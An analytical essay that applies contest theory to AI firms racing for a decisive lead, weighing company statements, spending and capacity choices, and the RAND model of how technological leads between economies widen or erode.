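If a firm must lead by two standard deviations to win, the prize is still worth as much as before, but the firms spend almost as if it did not exist. A required lead of half a standard deviation reduces the incentive to spend by only 12 percent, though it lowers the chance that anyone wins from 100 percent to about 62 percent. Nalebuff and Stiglitz recommended that employers require a lead, because a modest one lets them pay out fewer prizes without losing much effort.

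The same required lead can be large or small depending on how much luck there is. If luck typically moves the gap between two AI firms by three months (one standard deviation), a required lead of six months is two standard deviations, and evenly matched firms have little reason to race for it. If faster technical progress then cut the required lead to three months, and luck stayed the same, their incentive to race would more than quadruple.

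### Buying the lead

In the table, neither firm tries to buy the required lead outright because luck is large compared with the prize. A lead of two standard deviations would cost 120 in extra spending, for an expected prize of 90. If a standard deviation of luck were worth only 20 of spending, the same lead would cost 40. The calculation for level firms then has each spending about 13 and expecting a profit of about 9. But a firm that alone raised its budget to 80 would have a 91 percent chance of winning the prize if it existed, and would expect a profit of about 36, so the firms would not stay level for long.

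Nalebuff and Stiglitz noticed a related problem in contests that don't require a minimum lead. When luck plays only a small part, there is no equilibrium in which everyone makes the same fixed effort. Requiring a lead does not remove this problem if one firm can afford to spend enough to gain that lead.

When luck plays no part, a player can win only by outspending its rival by the required lead. In *All-pay auctions with ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson, 2016), players typically randomize between spending enough to tie and spending enough to win, and average spending does not steadily rise or fall as the required lead grows. *Behavior in All-Pay Auctions with Ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Sheremeta) reports the same pattern in laboratory contests where each player got half the prize after a tie. A larger required lead should therefore reduce spending only when luck matters a lot or when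 the lead costs more than it is worth.

### Near the threshold

If one firm gets ahead, through luck or an earlier advantage, its incentive to spend rises quickly at first. In the first example, where winning requires a lead of two standard deviations, an extra dollar of spending raises a firm's expected winnings from the prize by about 8 cents if it has no lead, 36 cents if it is one standard deviation ahead, and 60 cents if it is two ahead. Spending has its greatest effect at two standard deviations, where the firm has an even chance of winning. With a larger lead, the incentive falls because the firm is likely to win anyway.

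The trailing firm has a much smaller chance of winning the prize. If it is one standard deviation behind, it needs a swing of three standard deviations to win, and each dollar it spends on the prize returns less than one cent. It may still spend heavily if the leader's victory would destroy its business. A dollar spent stopping the leader from crossing the threshold is then worth the trailing firm's loss multiplied by the density the leader faces. If the trailing firm would lose as much as the leader would win, both have the same incentive to spend. The simple hybrid payoff omits this incentive because losers keep their market revenue under it.

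For level firms, that possible loss adds to the prize. The payoff from a draw does not affect how much they spend, because an extra dollar is as likely to turn a defeat into a draw as to turn a draw into a win. If winning brings 90, losing costs 30 and a draw brings nothing, each firm spends as if the prize were 120. It would spend the same if a draw paid 20. Similarly, Goel and Goyal (2023) find in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* that when ties must be broken, the rule for breaking them does not affect the effort of equal rivals. When rivals are unequal, both try less hard the more often ties go to the stronger one.

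### Two reasons for a draw

A race can end without a winner because the firms finish too close together or because none of them gets far enough. Models of patent races often include the second case, since every firm may fail to make the discovery. With two firms, a firm's chance of winning is x/(s + x + y), where x is its own spending, y is its rival's, and a larger s makes failure more likely. *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) derives this rule from general principles about how winning chances should behave.

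With no market and an expected prize of 90, each of two firms spends 22.5 when s is zero. When s is 30, each spends 17.8 and there is a 46 percent chance that nobody wins. When s reaches 90, neither spends anything. In this patent-race case, a draw becomes less likely if both firms spend more. If a firm must instead beat its rival by a margin, raising both budgets together does not make a decisive result more likely. A decisive-advantage prize could fail to appear in either case.

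*Contests with the Probability of a Draw* (Jia, 2012) derives the firms' chances of winning from their random performance, with a draw when the race is too close. In one version, a firm must outperform its rival by some ratio to win. For a prize of 90 and R = 1, Goel and Goyal's formula for that version gives spending of 22.5 each when any lead is enough, 20 when the winner must do twice as well as its rival, and 7.4 when it must do ten times as well. Spending falls more slowly as the required ratio rises than it does under the bell curve, because extreme luck is more common in Jia's model. Jia also found that contests with draws can have several equilibria, so the rules alone may not determine how hard the firms compete.

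The possibility of a draw can leave effort unchanged or raise it. In *Contests with draws*, Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019) describe two candidates for promotion, where a candidate must win both of two tasks to be promoted. If they are equally matched, each has a 25 percent chance of winning outright, compared with 50 percent if draws were impossible. Yet for a prize of 90, each still spends 22.5, because more effort improves the odds on both tasks. Their expected profit falls from 22.5 to zero. A slightly weaker requirement, which gives each a 35 percent chance of outright victory, raises spending to about 23.9. With three or more players, the possibility of a draw always lowered effort in their model.

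Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak also report that models in which draws are most likely between evenly matched teams fit soccer results better than the patent-race rule does. This is reasonable evidence about soccer, but nobody has comparable data on decisive technological leads. The choice between these models for AI therefore has to rest on judgment about how such a lead would arise.

Requiring a clear margin of victory may encourage effort even when firms are unevenly matched. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, consider two firms that compete on several technologies at once, one with lower costs than the other. If the rules cannot favor a particular firm, the rule that produces the most total effort gives the whole prize to a firm that wins by a sufficient margin and otherwise splits it equally. The weaker firm keeps trying because it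 still gets half the prize if it loses narrowly, and the stronger firm keeps trying because it needs a clear win to get the full prize. A lagging AI firm would be in a similar position if staying close to the leader were enough to save its business.

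## What firms believe, and what happens when they disagree

So far we have assumed that every firm holds the same belief about the prize, but real companies probably disagree. One developer may expect someone to gain a lasting lead in AI, while another that sells to the same customers expects ordinary competition to continue.

### A believer against a skeptic

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and sharpness is 1. A firm's stake is the total value it thinks it is competing for. A skeptic thinks it is competing only for the market, so its stake is 100. A believer also expects a prize, and its belief multiplied by the value of the prize is 300, so its stake is 400. Under the earlier formula, two skeptics spend 25 each and two believers spend 100 each.

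If a believer faces a skeptic, write x for the believer's spending and y for the skeptic's. The earlier condition for the most profitable amount becomes:

400y/(x + y)² = 1 for the believer

100x/(x + y)² = 1 for the skeptic

Together these conditions give 400y = 100x, so the believer spends four times as much as the skeptic. Putting x = 4y into the believer's condition gives 400y/(25y²) = 1, so the skeptic spends 16 and the believer 64.

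| Firms | Stakes | Spending | Total spending | Payoffs if there is no prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two skeptics | 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| Believer and skeptic | 400 and 100 | 64 and 16 | 80 | 16 and 4 |
| Two believers | 400 and 400 | 100 and 100 | 200 | −50 and −50 |

The skeptic spends less against a believer than it would against another skeptic. The believer's spending makes customers more expensive to win, and if the skeptic still spent 25, its last dollar would bring in only about 81 cents. One firm's hope of a prize therefore does not by itself lead a doubting rival to spend more. The believer's spending still reduces the skeptic's profit from 25 to 4.

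A lone believer also cannot push total spending high. With two firms, the total equals the product of their stakes divided by their sum, which is always less than the smaller stake. Even with a stake of 10,000 instead of 400, the believer would spend only about 98 and the skeptic about 1. A second believer removes this limit. Two believers spend 200 between them, and a skeptic entering as a third firm would get back only 50 cents on its first dollar, so it would do better to stay out.

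The four-to-one ratio also appears outside proportional contests. Goel and Goyal find that the ratio of spending equals the ratio of the stakes in a class of contests where the difference between the two efforts determines the odds. Lower costs can offset a smaller stake, however. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a version of the proportional contest in which players differ in both their stakes and their cost per unit of effort. In that version, a skeptic that could buy computing power at a quarter of the believer's price would buy as much as the believer, so a firm with cheap chips might keep up in a race it did not believe in.

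The believer spends 64 instead of 100 because its rival is not trying very hard. Real competitors may not ease off. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) studies unequal ability rather than unequal stakes. In its basic model, both contestants try less hard as the gap between them widens, the weaker because it will probably lose and the stronger because it expects the weaker to give up. But in data from darts tournaments, the stronger players did not follow this pattern. If a believer spent 100 whatever its rival did, the skeptic would do best to spend nothing.

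### What each firm thinks the other believes

In the example, each firm knows the other's stake. If the skeptic mistook the believer for another skeptic, it would spend 25. The believer's best reply would be 75, and the skeptic's profit would be zero. The skeptic is also worse off if the believer mistakes it for another believer and spends 100 to keep up. Both firms therefore have some reason to make their real views known.

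The believer has a reason to exaggerate as well. If it convinces the skeptic that its stake is 1,000, the skeptic expects very heavy spending and cuts its own from 16 to about 8. The believer can then spend about 49 instead of 64, and its expected payoff rises from 256 to about 293. Confident public statements about a coming decisive lead could serve this purpose, so they are not straightforward evidence of what a company's leaders think.

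Exaggeration can also backfire. The skeptic might conclude that its rival knows something it doesn't and start to believe in the prize too. If that raised the skeptic's stake to 400, the original believer's expected payoff would fall from 256 to 100.

### Fear of being shut out

A firm may see nothing to gain from a decisive lead and still worry about a rival getting one. Suppose the skeptic now gives a probability q to such a lead being possible, and thinks that a rival's victory would cost it L. If s is the skeptic's share of total spending, its rival wins with probability 1 − s, and the skeptic's payoff is

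100s − (1 − s)qL − y = s(100 + qL) − qL − y

The separate term −qL is the same however much the skeptic spends, so it doesn't affect the decision. The rest is an ordinary contest with a stake of 100 + qL, so a possible loss adds to the stake just as it did when winning required a minimum lead. If qL is 300, the skeptic's stake is 400 and both firms spend 100, even though only one wants the prize.

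| Skeptic's expected loss (qL) | Believer spends | Skeptic spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 50 | 79 | 30 | 109 |
| 100 | 89 | 44 | 133 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 900 | 82 | 204 | 286 |

An expected loss equal to the value of the market nearly triples the skeptic's spending. The believer spends more too, because it now has a serious rival. In the last row, the firm that fears losing spends more than twice as much as the firm that hopes to win.

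These losses are large compared with the market, but they may be realistic. A market worth 100 might be one year's revenue, and a rival with a lasting lead could take every later year's revenue too. If L is 3,000, a probability q of 10 percent gives a qL of 300. A firm that thinks a decisive lead is impossible expects no such loss, because its q is zero.

Fear of a rival's victory can lead firms into a race that neither wants. Suppose each firm expects to lose 300 if its rival is certain to win, and sees no benefit in winning itself. Each still spends 100, receives 50 from the market and expects to lose 150 from the chance that its rival wins, so its expected payoff is −200. If both spent 25, each would expect −125. But if only one firm stopped spending, its rival would be certain to win, and the firm that stopped would expect −300.

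*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes a related argument. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work, when that AI might cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

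Their firms lose no matter who causes the catastrophe, whereas a firm that fears exclusion loses only if a rival wins. If the skeptic in the payoff above faced a loss that did not depend on who won, and could not make that loss less likely, the loss would be another constant and would not change its spending. Fear of exclusion does change its spending, because the firm can make exclusion less likely by spending more.

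Distrust can have a similar effect when firms agree about everything else. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops developing AI, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms continue forever in every equilibrium, even though each would prefer to stop if the other did.

### A prize that replaces the market

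In the hybrid payoff, losers keep their customers, but a truly decisive lead might put an end to the market, leaving the winner with D and everyone else with nothing. A firm's payoff is then its share of V if there turns out to be no prize, plus its chance of winning D if there is one, minus its spending. With n identical firms and equal beliefs, the same steps as before give

x\* = (n − 1)[(1 − q)V + qRD]/n² = (n − 1)[V + q(RD − V)]/n²

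A stronger belief now raises spending only if RD is greater than V. A firm that expects the market to disappear will spend less on winning customers, because that money would be wasted. For spending to rise overall, the prize has to be large enough, or the contest for it sharp enough, to offset that cut.

Two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each believes there is a 50 percent chance that the prize is real. With a prize of 300 and a sharpness of 1, each firm spends 50. Each would spend 62.5 if the prize were added to the market's value instead of replacing it. With a prize of only 60, each spends 20, less than the 25 that each of two skeptics would spend. At a sharpness of 0.5, even a prize of 150 lowers spending slightly, to about 22 each.

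In the earlier three-firm example, where the prize was a hundred times the size of the market, the distinction hardly matters. With a 10 percent belief, each firm spends $21.8 billion instead of $22 billion. Belief would reduce spending only if firms expected much less from winning, perhaps because they thought a government would seize the winning system or the winner would have to share most of its gains. The formula already includes the revenue that losers give up, so L should include only losses beyond that.

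### What companies have said

Anthropic gave investors one of the clearest statements of belief in a lasting lead, in fundraising slides that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. According to Slashdot's summary of TechCrunch's report, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

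The slides referred to companies in the plural, so the prize they described may not be a decisive advantage, although it sounds like one. A small group of leaders that nobody else could catch might go on competing with one another for years, dividing revenue much as firms do in the market model. Anthropic may have meant only that new entrants would have no chance, in which case its established rivals could still compete. It was also raising money, and investors are more likely to back a member of a leading group that will soon be closed to newcomers.

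People at Google and OpenAI have expressed the opposite view. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a month after the TechCrunch report, a Google engineer argued that neither company had a "moat", or lasting defense against competitors. The memo was one employee's opinion, not company policy. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

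Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, thought it was too early to tell. Around the fall of 2023, he described the industry as "three steps into this marathon", according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Someone with this view could still expect a permanent winner.

Executives have also described the danger of falling behind. On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of falling behind was higher.

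Both remarks fit a fear of exclusion, but they also fit a large, ordinary market in which a company that builds too few data centers has to turn customers away. Pichai added that Google could put extra infrastructure to other uses, so it would not lose everything it had spent if it built too much. That is an ordinary business reason to prefer building too much over building too little, and it would apply even if no lead could last.

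OpenAI's founders wrote about a rival's victory more directly. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". The emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, are better evidence than a speech or a sales pitch because the founders were not writing for the public. They describe a loss to the world more than a loss of revenue. But they are old, and OpenAI has since become a much larger business with many more people making its decisions.

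OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its stock market listing in 2027. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. For such a firm, L could include the harm it thinks a less careful winner would do to everyone else.

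Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his paraphrase, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Losing could mean permanent exclusion or a few bad years. Companies also have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, since investors can sue over one that was left out. A prospectus will therefore tend to be more alarming than fundraising slides, even if the company's beliefs have not changed.

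Anthropic's statements about faster progress are more specific. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes progress twice as fast, so that one year brings as much as two years would otherwise have brought. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
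- On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had failed to notice an acceleration in time in the past.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

A day before the last of these, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic therefore appears to expect something like the feedback that could turn a small lead into a large one.

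If AI doubled the pace of research at every major developer, none would pull ahead, although each month of an existing lead would represent more progress. Anthropic's handling of its evidence may be a better sign of how it sees its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's data on acceleration, and Anthropic removed parts of the published assessment. Zinner reports that Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use the information, but companies protect trade secrets in ordinary markets too.

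At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had taken the same position as a company, supporting a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions.

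Both men cited the public good, and they may well have meant it. But every contest in this section, even the one between two skeptics, would also lead firms to prefer a joint slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita similarly remarks that a company's call for industry-wide rules need not be pure public spirit, because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. Support for a joint pause is therefore weak evidence that a company believes in a decisive prize.

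### Whether spending reveals belief

Spending might seem a more reliable guide to what firms believe than their statements, since it is expensive to fake. Under the formula, firms that compete only for a market always spend less than their revenue, so a firm that spends more than it earns would have to be competing for something else.

Comparing a firm's computing spending with its revenue does not reliably show whether it believes in a decisive lead, because firms spend on the basis of future revenue and outsiders can see only past revenue. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160 percent of its revenue in 2025 but 48 percent in the first half of 2026. With revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, it must have spent about $7.3 billion on computing that year. Its revenue in the next six months alone was $16.3 billion. An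 observer in 2025 could have taken the spending as a sign of belief in a decisive lead, but growth in the ordinary market was enough to justify it.

The same problem applies to the sums that Anthropic has since promised to spend. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue of $68 billion, but the commitments run over roughly two decades and average about $45 billion a year. Anthropic could pay these bills without winning anything permanent, provided that its revenue held up and its other costs stayed under control.

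Some companies expect a far larger market. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a blog essay, cites a prospectus in which SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, estimates its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in business applications. The world spends only $5 to $6 trillion on information technology and software. According to the essay, this implies that SpaceX is counting on AI spending to replace spending on office workers' wages. The essay also argues that the windfall expected for the first company to reach AGI does not exist. But a company that thought it had even a modest chance of capturing a few percent of $28.5 trillion could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting to shut out its competitors.

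Scarcity gives companies another reason to spend early. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the race to go public first as a contest for money to secure chips, data centers and staff. Firms that fear a shortage will sign contracts early whatever they believe about a lasting lead. Price also favors long contracts. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that it pays significantly more for computing power under short-term commitments than for comparable power under multi-year ones.

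Anthropic has not spent most of its money, which counts against an all-out race. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A firm that put an extremely high value on winning soon would probably spend faster if it could. But the chip shortage may have left Anthropic with nothing to buy, and it may need much of the cash for commitments it has already made. Other firms are still raising money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, and suggests that Anthropic's lead could therefore be fleeting.

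How a company divides its computing power would be better evidence of whether it is pursuing a decisive advantage than how much it buys, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or train the next model. A company that turns away profitable customers to free up chips for research is giving up money now for a later gain. That gain could come from selling better products, so the choice suggests the company is pursuing a decisive advantage only if it gives up more than later sales could repay.

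Suppose a firm gives up $10 billion in sales to do research that it expects to add $4 billion in profit through better products. Better products don't explain the other $6 billion. If the research raises the firm's chance of winning a decisive prize by one percentage point and lowers its rival's chance by the same amount, the sacrifice makes sense only if q(D + L) is at least $600 billion. An outsider with figures like these could put a lower limit on the firm's hopes and fears combined. Keeping a finished model off the market indefinitely, with no safety or legal reason, would be similar evidence.

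Anthropic's known choices suggest that it believes it is competing for market share rather than a decisive-advantage prize. On SaaStr, the investors Harry Stebbings, Jason Lemkin and Rory O'Driscoll said the company was selling as much as its computing power allowed, allocated scarce capacity to maximize revenue, and had stopped subsidizing its heaviest users on fixed-price plans. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) quoted again in June, Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. This evidence is not strong, because it consists of commentary from outsiders and a remark by a chief executive who was courting investors. A firm that believed in the prize might also maximize revenue now to pay for research later.

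Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Paying extra to get computing power immediately could be a sign of a race, but it could equally be a response to waiting customers, and revenue did rise from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the two quarters. Knowing how much of the short-term computing went to research would help settle the question.

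A firm's reaction to its rivals also reveals something about its stake. In the two-firm contest, the best reply to a rival that spends y is √(Sy) − y, where S is the firm's own stake. This rises with y only while S is more than four times y. If the rival raises its spending from 64 to 70, a skeptic with a stake of 100 should cut its budget from 16 to about 14, while a believer with a stake of 400 should raise its budget from 96 to about 97. A company that keeps raising its budget when its rivals raise theirs therefore probably has a very large stake, but that stake could consist entirely of expected market revenue.

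News about how long leads last should make the two motives easier to tell apart. Suppose a laboratory found a cheap way to copy any leading model within weeks, and customers' demand for AI stayed the same. A firm spending to gain a lasting lead would cut back sharply, while a firm competing for next year's sales would cut back only as far as copying reduced the revenue it could earn from a better model.

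None of these tests separates hope of winning from fear of exclusion, since both raise the stake in the same way. A firm's attitude to a rule that reliably kept anyone from gaining a decisive lead would distinguish them better. Two believers with stakes of 400 each expect to gain 100 from racing, but only 25 from the market under the rule, so they should oppose it. Two firms racing only out of fear should welcome the rule, because it would turn an expected loss of 200 into a gain of 25. Hassabis was asked at Davos about a pause, which hopeful firms could also support, since they would save money and keep their chances of winning later.

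## Whether a technological lead would last

In most technologies, imitation erodes leads. A firm that spends heavily to gain a permanent lead in AI, or to stop a rival from gaining one, expects AI to be different. Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage, which RAND published in February 2026, is the most explicit account of how AI would have to differ.

### Three gaps between two economies

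The model tracks three gaps between a leading economy and a following one. The technology gap, T, is how much better the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, U, is how much more widely the leader uses them. The hardware gap, H, covers chips, data centers and the power to run them. All three are logarithms, so zero means the two economies are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

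Suppose hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has worn off. The gaps then change each year by these amounts:

change in T = βU − aT

change in U = ρT − bU

An economy that uses AI more widely gains data and experience that improve its systems, and β is the strength of that learning. Better systems are also worth using in more places, and ρ is the strength of that effect. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology at rate a, and the deployment gap closes at rate b as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts the leader's existing ones. With no other effects, an erosion rate of 0.14 per year would halve a gap in about five years.

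Let a and b both be 0.2, and β and ρ both 0.3. If the deployment gap stayed at 1, the technology gap would settle at 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, where learning just offsets copying. A technology gap of 1.5 would in turn support a deployment gap of 2.25. That is more than the original 1, so the lead widens. If β and ρ were only 0.1, a deployment gap of 1 would support a technology gap of 0.5, which would support a deployment gap of only 0.25, and the lead would shrink. In general, the lead widens without any self-improving AI when

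βρ > ab

The feedback between deployment and learning then exceeds the combined force of diffusion and saturation, and even a tiny lead grows.

Self-improving AI is a separate way a technological lead can last. If better AI directly speeds up AI research, and does so faster than the follower can copy, the rate a is negative and the lead widens whatever the values of β and ρ.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use AI only as widely as its hardware allows, so H replaces U in the technology equation. The richer economy can invest more in hardware, and μ measures how strongly an income gap adds to the hardware gap, which otherwise closes at a rate c. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is T + H. If a and c are 0.2 and β is 0.9, a hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of 4.5 and an income gap of 5.5. With μ at 0.1, reinvestment adds 0.55 a year to the hardware gap while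 erosion removes 0.2, so the lead widens. With μ at 0.01, reinvestment adds only 0.055 and the lead shrinks. In general, the lead widens if βμ > a(c − μ).

A shortage of chips therefore does not necessarily help the follower, but this route needs a great deal of investment. In the example, the break-even value of μ is about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, 0.003 roughly matches today's spending on cloud infrastructure as a share of world output, and 0.1 represents a wartime effort of 10 percent of output.

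### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma drew the other values uniformly at random from wide ranges. A run counted as extreme dominance if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that threshold.

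| Outcome after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead erodes | 21% |
| The lead tends to widen, but income stays below 100 times | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme dominance more likely but hardly changed how often leads eroded. When investment was quick, 46 percent of runs reached the 100-fold gap with a 3-month head start, and 62 percent did with a 24-month one.

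Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that ended in extreme dominance. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80, and the feedback between deployment and learning drove two by itself. Economies that start with this feedback usually run short of hardware as they expand, and reinvestment then becomes the main driver.

The 51 percent figure depends heavily on the input ranges, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma let the parameter a vary from 0.30 (fast erosion) to −0.50 (strong self-improvement), so about 62 percent of the runs had self-improving AI from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, against about 5 percent of the others. Assuming a 10 percent chance of self-improvement that outruns copying would give about a 13 percent chance of extreme dominance, and assuming a 50 percent chance would give about 42 percent.

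Even these figures may be too high. To find the most extreme value of *a*, Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates its AI research, that the leader's software then improves four times as fast, that half of software progress counts toward the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. These assumptions add about 0.5 to the gap each year. The simulations instead treat 0.5 as a proportional growth rate, so a large lead grows much faster than it would from a steady advantage in speed.

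Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. The strong version of each policy is three times as forceful as the weak one.

| Runs in which the follower avoids a 100-fold gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
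|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI, denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-improving AI, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No self-improving AI, denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No self-improving AI, containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

If the follower acts earlier, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI, but that share falls quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. The results support this conclusion better for self-improving AI than for the slower routes, where tripling the force of denial from the same late start raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. Runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer, so a firm hoping to win by accumulation should expect governments to have time to respond.

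### From economies to firms

Sytsma assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labor, so the leader can keep adding AI workers without running short of people for the tasks AI does badly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that dominance is still possible, though its timing and form would probably change. Sytsma also assumes that the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, a widening lead could level off at a very large but finite size.

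A bigger problem with using the model to set a firm's belief q is that it describes two economies, and the leading one could contain several AI developers that compete as hard as ever. A firm that accepts the 13 percent figure, but sees only a one-in-four chance that a single company would hold the lead, should use a q of about 3 percent. In the earlier example of three firms and a $900 billion prize, that q would still raise each firm's spending from $2 billion to about $8 billion.

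Leads probably erode faster between firms than between economies. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, and rivals sell to the same customers. A company with little AI revenue can also raise money from investors or fund research from its other businesses, whereas a poor country has less to invest.

### Signs that leads erode

Independent rankings give little sign that any developer is out of reach. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google had not been so close to the top since February, and the Gemini model it released in early September had scored only 157. By December 3, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was in front on a different index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How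 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

The lag between proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
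|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These releases run from 2024 to December 2026 and show no clear trend in the lag. If the best proprietary models improved faster over that period, the followers must have sped up too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of the lag is close to the average of about four months that it cites from the research group Epoch AI.

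A lag of a few months suggests that a lead erodes very fast by the standards of the RAND model. If followers improved only by copying, closing a fixed fraction of the gap each year, a steady four-month lag would imply an erosion rate a of about 3, ten times the fastest in Sytsma's simulations. At that rate, the feedback between deployment and learning would be too weak to widen a lead for most of the values Sytsma considered. The real rate is lower because followers also make their own discoveries.

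Benchmark scores may make followers look closer than they are. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. But they think the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

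Cloutier and colleagues also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (units of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Customers are evidently willing to use models from outside the leading firms. The evidence is indirect, though, because token volume does not measure how many customers left OpenAI or Anthropic and how many use several models at once. A trillion tokens from a cheap model also brings in much less money than a trillion from an expensive one.

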